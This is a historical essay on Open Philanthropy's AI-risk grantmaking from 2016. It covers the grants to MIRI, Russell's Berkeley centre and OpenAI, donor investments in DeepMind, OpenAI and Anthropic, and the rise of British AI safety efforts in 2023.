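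## Open Philanthropy from 2016: a professional staff choosing grants

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky concluded that donors would probably do more for the Singularity Institute's mission by withholding their money. Four years later, at Open Philanthropy, which advised Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna on their giving, he made AI risk a major priority and recommended a grant to the same institute. Unlike the earlier donors, Open Philanthropy employed people full time to look for grants, investigate them and decide whether to renew them. Its staff also published their reasoning in unusual detail, which makes it easier to compare what they expected in 2016 with what happened.

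### How Karnofsky changed his mind

In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky traced his views to 2007, when he co-founded GiveWell and first met supporters of the Singularity Institute. He accepted that very powerful AI was possible and that it would not necessarily share human values. But he felt unqualified to judge the institute's arguments, so he looked at who endorsed them and found hardly anyone with relevant expertise. He assumed a subject this important would have experts, and that they had strong objections they had not bothered to write down. His 2012 argument about tools and agents was partly a guess at what those objections were.

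He began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013, where he met more people who worked on machine learning. He gathered that most of their colleagues had no particular reasons to dismiss AI risk, but took no interest in it or avoided it for fear of looking unserious. Karnofsky skimmed Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before it was published in 2014, and thought it made much the same case as the institute, though more carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it. Instead it won a good deal of praise, Stuart Russell agreed that the problem was real, and Karnofsky saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015 persuaded him that the hidden objections did not exist. He concluded that no academic field had real expertise on the subject.

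The technology had also changed. Deep learning made it harder than he had expected to see why a system behaved as it did. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, suggested that agents might be easier to build than tools.

Karnofsky was right that silence from experts is weak evidence if they have never studied the question. But a donor who believes, as he now did, that no experts exist has nobody outside his circle to correct him. He decided to give more weight to arguments popular in the effective altruism community. By then he shared a house with Nick Beckstead, formerly of Bostrom's institute at Oxford. He thought his changing social circle had influenced him only slightly.

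Earlier donors had helped to persuade him. Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* at the institute that James Martin's gift had helped to start, and Jaan Tallinn paid for the Puerto Rico conference. Recruiting a much richer donor may have been the most valuable result of those gifts. Open Philanthropy began funding the subject more than ten years after Peter Thiel did, when some respected scientists had already taken it up, so it was hardly the lone experimenter that Reich's discovery argument describes.

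### The case for the cause

Open Philanthropy chose causes by their importance, their neglectedness and their tractability, meaning how likely extra work was to make progress.

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) based the importance of AI risk on the idea of transformative AI, meaning AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Such AI would not have to match people at everything. It could qualify, for example, by being able to do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology with effects on that scale, or by being able to do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 at a similar cost to employing people.

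Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 percent or more. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support this figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1 percent. Others thought the question premature. Karnofsky quoted Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, who had compared working to stop AI from turning evil with combating overpopulation on Mars.

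Karnofsky found surveys of researchers of little help. In the one he considered most useful, the median date for a 10 percent chance of a machine that could do most human professions was 2024, and the mean was 2034. He suspected that people had replied off the cuff and that respondents were unusually enthusiastic about the technology. He relied more on long discussions of the remaining technical obstacles with three friends, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. All three worked on AI, but he acknowledged that they were fairly junior and did not represent the profession. Most of the conversations were private, so nobody else could check how he had reached his own 10 percent estimate, and he did not expect to convince many readers.

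Karnofsky expected AI to do more good than harm. He worried about its misuse by terrorists or authoritarian governments, and about accidents in which a capable system pursued a badly specified goal. He did not think a catastrophic accident was very likely, but he thought the stakes were high enough that even a small chance justified a large effort.

Karnofsky considered these risks neglected but found few organisations that could use a large grant straight away. In 2016 he expected the new programme to draw more heavily on senior staff time than on money. This fits Open Philanthropy's experience of the 2015 grant competition, when about $7 million covered most of the strong proposals. The field lacked researchers and institutions, and a donor would have to help create them before it could spend much more.

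His biggest doubt had long been whether the problem was tractable, since early research might be irrelevant to later systems. He came to think the research was worth supporting anyway, because it would leave more technically trained people thinking about the risks by the time those systems arrived.

Before committing itself, Open Philanthropy asked 35 AI researchers it did not know well to discuss its plans, and it tried especially hard to reach sceptics. By May 2016 it had spoken to 25. About three-quarters were tenure-track academics or senior researchers at company laboratories. Its staff met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, and most of the researchers seemed broadly supportive.

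The conversations are weak evidence that the plans were good. Most of the researchers had not thought much about the risks, and a few prominent people who were probably very sceptical declined to talk. Reich complains that people who want grants rarely criticise a foundation honestly, and this may apply here.

Karnofsky listed his remaining doubts. He feared that he was in an echo chamber made up of his closest advisers and the effective altruism community. He thought AI companies might do all the necessary work themselves, or catastrophic accidents might be easy to prevent. He also worried that publicity would lead to premature regulation, which he thought would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive because AI systems in 2016 seemed to him to pose few risks and do much good.

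### Hits-based giving

In April 2016 Karnofsky described Open Philanthropy's approach to such speculative grants, which he called hits-based giving. Open Philanthropy was willing to fund work with a more than 90 percent chance of failure if success would be valuable enough. He considered a $1 million grant with a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 deaths as promising as a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500, because their expected value, the benefit multiplied by its probability, is the same.

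In an invented example, a donor with $10 million can fund either ten health programmes, each certain to prevent 500 deaths, or ten research projects, each with a 5 percent chance of preventing 20,000 deaths and otherwise achieving nothing. Each research project would prevent an expected 0.05 × 20,000, or 1,000, deaths, twice as many as a health programme. But if the research projects succeed or fail independently, the chance that all ten research projects fail is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60 percent.

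Suppose the donor was too optimistic, and each research project really has a 2 percent chance of success. Each would then prevent only 400 deaths on average, so the health programmes are better. The chance that all ten research projects fail would now be about 82 percent. Ten failures in a row are therefore likely whether the strategy is good or bad, so the donor can learn little from them about which it is.

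AI-risk grants are even harder to learn from because their results are not independent. If transformative AI is a century away or turns out to be easy to control, nearly all of them will have been unnecessary.

Karnofsky took encouragement from past philanthropy. The Rockefeller Foundation had paid for the crop research behind the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick had paid for crucial early work on the contraceptive pill. He acknowledged that people remember the successes and forget the failures, but doubted that this fully explained the pattern. Like Reich, he thought philanthropists were well placed to take such risks.

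The working rules he drew from this were much less like Reich's. Karnofsky wanted as few people as possible to make each decision, because a compromise among many was unlikely to produce anything exceptional. He did not expect to be able to justify every grant in writing. He also refused to exclude friends from giving advice or seeking money, since the best ideas might come from them. Staff had to tell the decision-makers about such connections and consult colleagues who did not share them. But in August 2017 Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about its staff's personal relationships with the organisations it funded, which made it harder for outsiders to judge whether Karnofsky's fear of an echo chamber was justified.

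### Russell's centre at Berkeley

A staff member investigated a potential grant, consulted advisers and wrote an internal case for it. In 2016 both Karnofsky and Tuna had to approve the grant. Other staff then wrote a public version of the case. Karnofsky separated investigation from public writing so that investigators would not avoid good grants that were hard to explain. Recipients of large grants usually saw the public version before it was published.

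Open Philanthropy gave $5,555,550 to Russell's centre mainly because of his reputation. Its *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* described him as more focused on the risks than any other mainstream academic of similar seniority known to its staff. The staff also expected a well-funded centre at a major university to establish the subject as a normal part of AI research. Their study of how philanthropists had built other fields suggested that successful efforts had often included new academic centres.

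Russell already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. Most of that money was committed, or soon would be, and he would not have announced the centre without substantial new funding. This is better evidence of additionality than exists for most of the grants described so far.

Russell had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy chose not to wait for the result, because competition was fierce and a decision was unlikely before spring 2017. Its grant may only have made the centre start sooner.

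Open Philanthropy also forecast a 50 percent chance that, in two years, the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would think it had a reasonably good reputation. Recording a probability was good practice, though the reputation target was modest, since one favourable adviser was enough. The grant averaged $1.1 million a year, so the centre needed other funding to reach the spending target.

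In 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $11,955,246 over five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021). That was more than twice as much per year as before. Open Philanthropy's staff were evidently satisfied, but their decision to renew the grant is not an independent assessment of the research.

### MIRI: poor reviews and growing grants

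Open Philanthropy examined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, far more thoroughly than it did Russell's plans. MIRI chose five of its best recent results, on subjects such as how a machine could reason reliably about its own reasoning. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed the work between them, but only one adviser and one staff member saw the newest result because MIRI wanted to keep it confidential. The programme officer Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. Staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

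The reviewers found most of the work difficult but unimpressive, though one paper was a clear exception. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they lacked time for the long discussions needed to understand the work. If MIRI was right, the reviews were almost useless as a test of its progress. But the prediction left Open Philanthropy with no practical way to find out if the research was bad.

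Open Philanthropy considered options from no grant to $1.5 million a year, and chose $500,000 for one year. Its reasons went well beyond the papers. MIRI had been writing about how to give machines good goals since 2001, when very few others were. It had also helped start other organisations and drawn in researchers who thought differently from those at AI companies. Staff also wanted to compensate MIRI for the time it had spent on the review. But they believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had put some mainstream researchers off the subject.

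Open Philanthropy's staff chose the amount partly to signal that they saw value in MIRI but did not fully endorse it. MIRI had at least $2.4 million in reserve, more than a year's spending, so the grant was probably not urgent. The staff wrote that in two years MIRI would probably need a stronger case for its research, or some other new achievement, to keep their support.

Open Philanthropy increased its grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) after one year. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support (2017)* attributed the increase largely to one outstanding machine-learning researcher's very positive review of MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Open Philanthropy's advisers were still sceptical on balance, but its staff now thought MIRI's research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. The staff were also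 less worried about appearing to endorse MIRI, since they had made several other grants in the field.

| Year of grant | Amount | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $500,000 |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1,250,000 |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | $1,326,250 |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | $3,851,875 |

The periods overlap, so MIRI received more in some years than the last column shows. MIRI expected Open Philanthropy to cover about 60 percent of its budget for 2020 and 2021 (MIRI 2020). Most of the 2020 grant came from Open Philanthropy's main funders, but $1.46 million came through a partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX.

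Open Philanthropy's view of the arguments for and against MIRI had changed little by the time of the 2019 grant. A committee that advised it on effective altruism organisations set the amount by combining its members' judgements. Open Philanthropy gave the same explanation for its 2020 grant, which was worth more than two and a half times as much per year as the $1.5 million it had declined to give in 2016, when it had strong reservations about MIRI's research.

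A hits-based funder is supposed to act on evidence like one enthusiastic expert among many doubters, but a weak project can easily have one enthusiast too. MIRI's later grants did not depend on another round of reviews like the one in 2016. In all, MIRI received $14.6 million, compared with $17.5 million for Russell's centre over a longer period. The thorough technical review seems to have had surprisingly little effect on how much money MIRI eventually got.

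### Building a field

Dewey (2017) explained the wider strategy in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. He imagined one world in which transformative AI surprised people who had barely considered it, and another in which experts had spent years studying the risks and criticising one another's work. He thought the second world was much more likely to cope. Nobody can run repeated experiments on the long-term future, so Open Philanthropy planned to measure how the field grew. Growth is easier to observe than safety, but paying for salaries and scholarships will usually make a field grow whether or not its research is useful.

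Dewey was fairly confident about how to build the technical side, because university departments already had people with the right skills. Besides funding Russell's centre, Open Philanthropy made a large grant to Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues in Montreal. It gave other professors small planning grants and discussed possible projects with them at length before offering more. This was very different from the open competition of 2015. These discussions probably made it easier to spot academics who were relabelling existing work, but they favoured people the staff already knew or thought to approach.

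It also began a fellowship for doctoral students, whom Dewey expected to produce many of the best ideas if they started on the subject early. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists $2.325 million for the class of 2019, $2.3 million for 2020, $1 million for 2021 and $1.84 million for 2022. Students who could win a fellowship could probably have found other funding for a doctorate, so the difference the programme made depends mostly on whether it changed what they chose to study.

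Policy was a harder field to fund. Dewey said that Open Philanthropy was "not really sure how to build this field", because the work required knowledge of both AI and world politics and no academic discipline taught both. Its policy grants until then had been scattered and experimental. In 2019 it nevertheless gave $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University in Washington. That was about ten times its first grant to Russell's centre.

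Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* drew inspiration from the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons after the Cold War. The programme shows how much good a government can do by managing a dangerous technology. However, the Soviet weapons already existed, and in 2019 people still disagreed about whether the AI that worried Open Philanthropy would arrive within their lifetimes.

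Open Philanthropy later funded independent evaluators, which test AI systems for dangerous abilities. One was the Alignment Research Center, founded by Paul Christiano, one of the advisers who had reviewed MIRI's papers. The center's staff tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. Open Philanthropy had also made a large grant to OpenAI in 2017.

*More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a September 2016 article, put Open Philanthropy's AI-risk grants up to then at about $7.5 million. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that Open Philanthropy spent $63.6 million on AI safety in 2024 alone. Annual totals drawn from the public database are minimums because, as *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* points out, some grants are not public.

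### How Open Philanthropy judged its results

After a year, Dewey applied the original criteria again. He still thought that the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was above 10 percent and that the field was highly neglected. He had become more optimistic about tractability because finding common ground with AI researchers had been easier than expected. However, he was assessing a programme he ran himself, and researchers' interest in a subject is at best an early sign of progress.

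In December 2016 *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposed a more direct test, counting how many of the grants had succeeded, and its author offered $1,500 to someone who would do the work. Counting the failures too would have been much more informative than listing successes, but most AI-risk grants were too recent to classify.

Open Philanthropy's own reviews mostly described successes. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024) claimed that Open Philanthropy had played a "(sometimes modest)" role in some of the year's most important developments across all its causes. The copy on Longterm Wiki, an archive of material about AI risk, credited the funder's early commitment to AI safety with raising awareness of the risks and contributing to the first steps to reduce them. It cited the worldwide press coverage of the Center for AI Safety, a grantee that had organised a public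 warning that AI could cause human extinction.

In 2016 Karnofsky feared that this sort of publicity might lead to premature regulation. AI had become far more powerful by 2023, so his organisation had good reason to change its mind. But he had not said in advance what would make regulation timely, which makes it hard to tell whether Open Philanthropy was following its original plan or had replaced it.

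Open Philanthropy later decided to stop funding the Center for AI Safety. It made a final grant of $1,866,559, enough for about a year, which gave the centre time to look for other donors.

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in 2025. According to Longterm Wiki, it has directed more than $4 billion to all causes since 2014, including over $1 billion in 2025. Its AI programme is now a fund called Navigating Transformative AI, which is open to other donors and has made more than 480 grants. The fund's page, as copied by Longterm Wiki, lists misuse, accidents and loss of control among the serious risks, much as Karnofsky did in 2016. The organisation has relaxed its requirement that causes be neglected. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025) explained that it sometimes enters well-funded areas if they are big enough to offer many good opportunities.

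### The 2016 judgements ten years later

The 20 years in Karnofsky's forecast end in 2036. By December 2026 AI had not met his detailed definition of transformative AI, since people still did most of the world's jobs. But it was solving famous mathematical problems and doing a growing share of the research at AI companies. Progress has been much closer to what Karnofsky thought possible than to what Ng's comparison with Mars suggested. But "at least 10 percent" was a cautious claim, compatible with almost any outcome. It was useful mainly because it gave Open Philanthropy a reason to start before the evidence was clear.

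The judgement that the field was neglected was only partly right. In 2017 Dewey said that few other funders had entered it, and he named two research priorities. One was reliability, because he was concerned about systems that behave well in training and then fail in unfamiliar conditions. DARPA announced its Assured Autonomy programme on much the same problem that year. His other priority was teaching machines goals that are hard to specify, and the claim of neglect was stronger there.

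Later events have also supported the technical advisers' doubts about MIRI. The most powerful AI systems have come from deep learning, and the advisers had thought MIRI's mathematical work least likely to help with systems of that kind. MIRI began some new lines of research in 2017, but in December 2020, eight months after announcing its largest grant, it reported limited progress on those too.

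## Donors who also financed AI companies

Companies built most of the deep-learning systems that overtook MIRI's research, and several donors to AI-risk research also financed those companies. Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk invested in DeepMind. Musk and Open Philanthropy gave to OpenAI, and Tallinn led the first investment in Anthropic. Tallinn and Open Philanthropy hoped to make the companies more careful, but critics think the money mainly helped the companies build dangerous systems sooner.

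### DeepMind

In 2010 Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former games designer, wanted money for a London company that would try to build artificial general intelligence. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, he spent a year trying to get invited to the annual Summit of the Singularity Institute, a charity that feared badly designed AI, because he hoped to meet Thiel there. According to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), he won Thiel's attention at a party by talking about chess, which he knew Thiel loved. Thiel, whom the charity had helped DeepMind find, became the company's first large investor. He put in about $2.25 million, some 70 percent of the first £2 million it raised.

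At the 2009 Summit, Thiel said his biggest fear was that the singularity, when machines would rapidly improve themselves, would take too long to arrive. He thought the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline. His public remarks do not suggest that he invested in DeepMind to keep it careful.

Tallinn said he did not take part in DeepMind's first funding round, replying to a writer who had described him and Thiel as the company's funders. His investment fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 percent of the company. He also sat on its board. Musk was another early investor, according to Kahn.

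Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Hodson puts the price at $600 million and the early investors' return at 5,000 percent. At that return, Thiel would have made a profit of about £70 million on his share of the first round. He gave the Singularity Institute $1.6 million over ten years.

Hodson's anonymous sources describe a contract between Google and DeepMind that gave an ethics board control over any general AI DeepMind built. All three DeepMind founders reportedly sat on the board, but the companies did not publish its membership. There is no sign that Thiel or Tallinn was behind the contract. Hassabis had his own reason to ask for such a contract, since he wanted to protect DeepMind's independence. Tallinn held 1 percent of the shares, too few to block the sale. DeepMind was to operate separately from Google, but in 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory.

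### Musk's gifts to OpenAI

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015, after deciding that "someone other than Google" should develop artificial general intelligence. By then, Google owned DeepMind, which Musk, Thiel and Tallinn had helped to finance.

Altman and Brockman planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not provide, according to emails published by OpenAI (2024). The nonprofit received about $133.2 million in gifts from 2016 to 2020, OpenAI (2025) told a court.

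Musk gave about $38 million of this, or 29 percent. The *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in his lawsuit against OpenAI, lists $12.7 million for office rent and payments of $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017. After the rent, the $38 million would cover only about five of these quarterly payments.

Musk was co-chair of the board but owned no shares. Much of his influence came from OpenAI's need for his next payment. In 2017 the founders realised they would need billions of dollars for computing power and discussed adding a for-profit company. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted most of the shares, initial control of the board and to be chief executive, and later proposed that OpenAI join his car company, Tesla. His co-founders refused.

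That September Musk told them he would stop paying until they committed to staying a nonprofit, because otherwise he was providing "free funding for you to create a startup". Altman and Brockman assured him they wanted to keep the nonprofit. In November Brockman wrote in his private notes that if they switched to a company three months later, "then it was a lie".

The loss of Musk's quarterly donations strained OpenAI's finances. Altman testified that it had "an extremely short runway of cash", according to The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and running costs. In 2018 OpenAI raised just under $50 million, half of what it wanted. Musk left the board in February 2018 but kept paying OpenAI's rent until September 2020.

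In March 2019 OpenAI announced a company whose investors could earn profits up to a cap, and moved its staff and nearly all its intellectual property there. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. A year earlier, after Altman told Microsoft about a different commercial venture, Microsoft's chief technology officer wrote to colleagues, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?"

Musk sued in 2024, accusing OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable purpose. OpenAI replied that he had attached no conditions to his gifts, and that he had no right to sue over them because he had given through another charity and then through donor-advised funds. A donor to such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction but gives up legal ownership of the money and can only advise on where it goes.

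Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the case go to trial. One precedent she cited was a donor's lawsuit over a chair in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles. The donor had specified what research the chair should support and which medical school would get the money if the university broke the terms. Musk's gifts had no comparable backup plan, and he had relied on his co-founders' assurances and his own power to stop paying.

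The court did not decide whether those assurances bound OpenAI. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its finding and dismissed his claims, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI*. Musk said he would appeal. The documents show that Musk tried to use his gifts to gain control, and that his co-founders kept accepting his rent payments after Brockman had privately admitted that they could not promise to remain a nonprofit.

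### A $30 million seat on the board

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years. As part of the agreement, Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee its work on safety and governance. OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed the larger arrangement.

Open Philanthropy (2017) expected the main benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than from what the money paid for. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than organisations that only studied the risks. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for research on keeping AI systems' goals in line with people's.

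Karnofsky had close personal ties to staff at OpenAI, which he helped oversee. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked there, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with him, and he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties.

Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was almost as large as the funder's total support for MIRI and Stuart Russell's centre. In an April blog post, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Benjamin Hoffman (2017) counted it as larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that OpenAI wanted the endorsement more than the money. The money probably mattered more than he thought, since Musk stopped his quarterly payments within months. If Open Philanthropy paid on schedule, its $10 million for 2018 was about a fifth of what OpenAI raised that year.

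Karnofsky was a director when OpenAI created its for-profit company and when Microsoft made its first two investments, in 2019 and 2021. The grant's main purpose was influence, and Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership had produced "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". A commenter in the online discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* had reviewed correspondence from the time and talked to Karnofsky, but offered only thin evidence of influence. The commenter said that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, and that it was hard to establish what any one director had changed.

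Researchers who left OpenAI to found Anthropic first tried to get its board to push Altman out, and failed, according to a New York Times report quoted by Willison in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*. The report dates the attempt to 2021, and Karnofsky was a director for most of that year. His ties to the Amodeis would have made it difficult for him to take their side.

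Karnofsky resigned that autumn because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was helping to start Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, had joined the board in September. She worked at CSET, a policy institute started with Open Philanthropy funding. In *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, Loeber infers that Karnofsky picked her to take his seat.

In November 2023 Toner and other directors used their legal power to remove Altman as OpenAI's chief executive, but he was back in his job within days. Toner and Tasha McCauley, another director at the time, later testified about concerns over his truthfulness. One critic in the *Sam Altman Open AI discussion thread* blamed the effective altruism movement for backing Altman with money and credibility before it had good reason to trust him.

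### Anthropic

On 28 May 2021 Anthropic, led by Dario and Daniela Amodei, announced that it had raised $124 million to build large AI systems that people could steer and understand (Anthropic, 2021). Tallinn led the round. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) also lists Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as investors. Moskovitz was investing in a competitor to OpenAI while the head of the grantmaker he funded sat on OpenAI's board.

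Tallinn offered to pay for safety research at OpenAI but put no money into OpenAI, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023), so Kahn's earlier description of him as an OpenAI backer seems wrong. When Tallinn heard that Dario Amodei was leaving to start a company, he got in touch immediately. He was pleased that it would focus on safety but worried about what he called "proliferation", because another strong competitor might speed everyone up.

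Tallinn argued for Luke Muehlhauser to join Anthropic's board rather than taking a seat himself. He trusted Muehlhauser, the former head of MIRI who by then worked at Open Philanthropy, to represent his worries. Tallinn invested again in Anthropic's next round, led by Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

### Displacing careless money

Tallinn told Semafor that he had wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". He reasoned that if someone was going to own part of an AI company, it should be someone who worried about the consequences and could press the managers to be careful.

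A donor can buy a stake in an AI company without increasing its funding only if other investors would have bought the same shares. In a hypothetical example, a company offers 20 percent of its shares for $100 million, and investors indifferent to safety would buy them all. If a donor worried about safety buys $40 million worth instead, the company raises the same amount, and the donor holds 8 percent of it.

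Suppose instead that the careless investors would have put in only $60 million. The donor's $40 million then displaces nobody and lets the company do more research. Even when the donor displaces other investors, those investors still have their $40 million and may invest it in a competitor.

The companies certainly found other money later, as the table shows.

| Company | Early funding | Later money from large companies |
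|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | £2 million in its first round | Google bought it for about $600 million in 2014 |
| OpenAI | $133.2 million in gifts, 2016 to 2020 | Microsoft agreed to invest $13 billion between 2019 and January 2023 |
| Anthropic | $124 million in its first round, 2021 | Google had invested $300 million by April 2023 |

Google's interest in 2014 does not show that anyone else would have backed DeepMind in 2010, when many AI researchers thought its goal was remote or impossible. Hassabis may have pursued Thiel for a year because he had few alternatives, or simply because he wanted a famous investor. Displacement is least plausible in this case, and Thiel did not give it as his reason for investing.

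OpenAI was a nonprofit when its early donors funded it, so they had no shareholders to displace. At most, they could keep less careful people from gaining influence over it. Its funding shortfall in 2018 also suggests that other donors were not competing to give.

Anthropic fits Tallinn's argument best. Some of its founders had worked on GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model, and Schmidt's investment shows that they could attract rich investors from outside the small circle of AI-risk donors. They could probably have raised much of the money without Tallinn, so his investment may well have displaced some money from other investors.

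Ownership did not give Tallinn much influence over the AI companies he had funded. In spring 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which he had co-founded, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. None of those companies, including Anthropic, signed it. Anthropic said it never signed petitions. Tallinn told Semafor, "Plan A failed", and complained that people in the industry worried in private but avoided acting in public.

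Tallinn still thought Anthropic was far more careful than its competitors, and said it had delayed releasing its chatbot, Claude, to deal with safety concerns. This is some evidence that it matters who runs an AI company, but weaker evidence that it matters who owns the shares, because Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over safety and might have delayed the release whoever had invested. Tallinn was no longer sure that anyone should be building such systems, and wanted governments to limit the computing power companies could use to train them.

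### Did the donors speed up the race?

Critics of the donors can point out that one company led to another. Thiel's money helped start DeepMind, which Google later bought. Musk and his co-founders started OpenAI so that Google would not be alone in developing general AI. Some OpenAI staff then left to start Anthropic because they thought OpenAI was not careful enough. Each group had a reason to think it would be safer than the last, but together they created three powerful competitors.

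People who worried about AI also helped make it more powerful. Dario Amodei, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, advanced the language models at OpenAI that led to ChatGPT. In an interview quoted in *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs*, Karnofsky acknowledged that some people thought OpenAI had been bad for the world. He agreed that, other things being equal, faster progress was bad because it left less time to prepare.

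The donors' main defence is that the companies would have found the money anyway. A commenter who had talked to Karnofsky put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without Open Philanthropy at "effectively 0%". This must be right, since OpenAI was more than a year old when it received the $30 million grant. The commenter thought that without it, OpenAI would probably have created its for-profit company sooner, or its first donors would have given more.

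Another participant in the board-seat discussion objected that OpenAI might have run out of money before it had a result impressive enough to attract Microsoft. The participant compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has perhaps a 1 percent chance of producing a breakthrough. With $100 million, the chance of at least one breakthrough is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 percent. An extra $30 million raises it to about 73 percent, but would make almost no difference if OpenAI already had $1 billion.

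The value of the grant to OpenAI depends on how much other money it could get. The defence in the discussion was that OpenAI could in theory draw on the $1 billion its founding donors had promised, and that it needed only enough from new investors to keep going, at whatever price they offered. The first part of this defence is weakened by the court documents, which show that the donors never came close to giving $1 billion and that the largest early donor had stopped his regular payments. Without Open Philanthropy, OpenAI would probably have survived, but perhaps with fewer experiments or a worse deal with its first investors.

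The companies' effect on the total danger is harder to estimate. Google would have kept working on AI without DeepMind, and a careful leading company may develop safety methods that others copy. But donors who bring powerful AI closer also leave less time for the research they fund.

Suppose that making a technology safe will take 200 researcher-years, and that ten researchers have 20 years before it arrives, which is just enough time. A donor pays for five more researchers but also invests in a company that brings the technology forward by eight years. The fifteen researchers now have 12 years and can complete only 180 researcher-years, so the field is less likely to be ready even though it has grown by half. A donor can therefore pioneer research on a neglected problem and still make the problem worse.

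Nobody knows the real numbers for AI. But anyone who defends the investments on the grounds that the companies would have found other money must apply the same test to the research grants. Russell was working on AI risk before he received a grant, and MIRI had other donors when Thiel left. If donors deserve credit only for research that would not have happened without them, Thiel's $2.25 million investment in building AI may be his strongest claim to have changed its course.

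## How governments took up the subject in 2023

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 led heads of government to take up AI within months. A year after the release, Britain and the United States each had an AI safety institute, and both institutes drew on people and ideas that donors had supported. Whether this was the kind of public adoption Reich has in mind depends on why the governments acted and who advised them.

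### Britain's taskforce and the Bletchley summit

Britain's effort began mainly as industrial policy. In April 2023 the government committed £100 million, then about $125 million, to a Foundation Model Taskforce, named for the large, general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* (2023), ministers planned to spend the money on infrastructure and on buying AI for public services, to give Britain "sovereign" capabilities of its own. They also promised to work on safety, partly because businesses and the public would not adopt systems they did not trust.

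The emphasis shifted after Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, took over as chair in June. He found that the department responsible employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI (the most capable systems). In September the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce. The Taskforce (2023) now described its mission as building a research team that could evaluate the risks of these systems, since otherwise companies would be "marking their own homework". Hogarth measured progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience, which rose from 3 in June to 150 by the end of October. The increase reflects fast hiring and does not measure the quality of the research.

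Britain hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The taskforce gave short demonstrations of misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Countries including the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that AI "poses significant risks".

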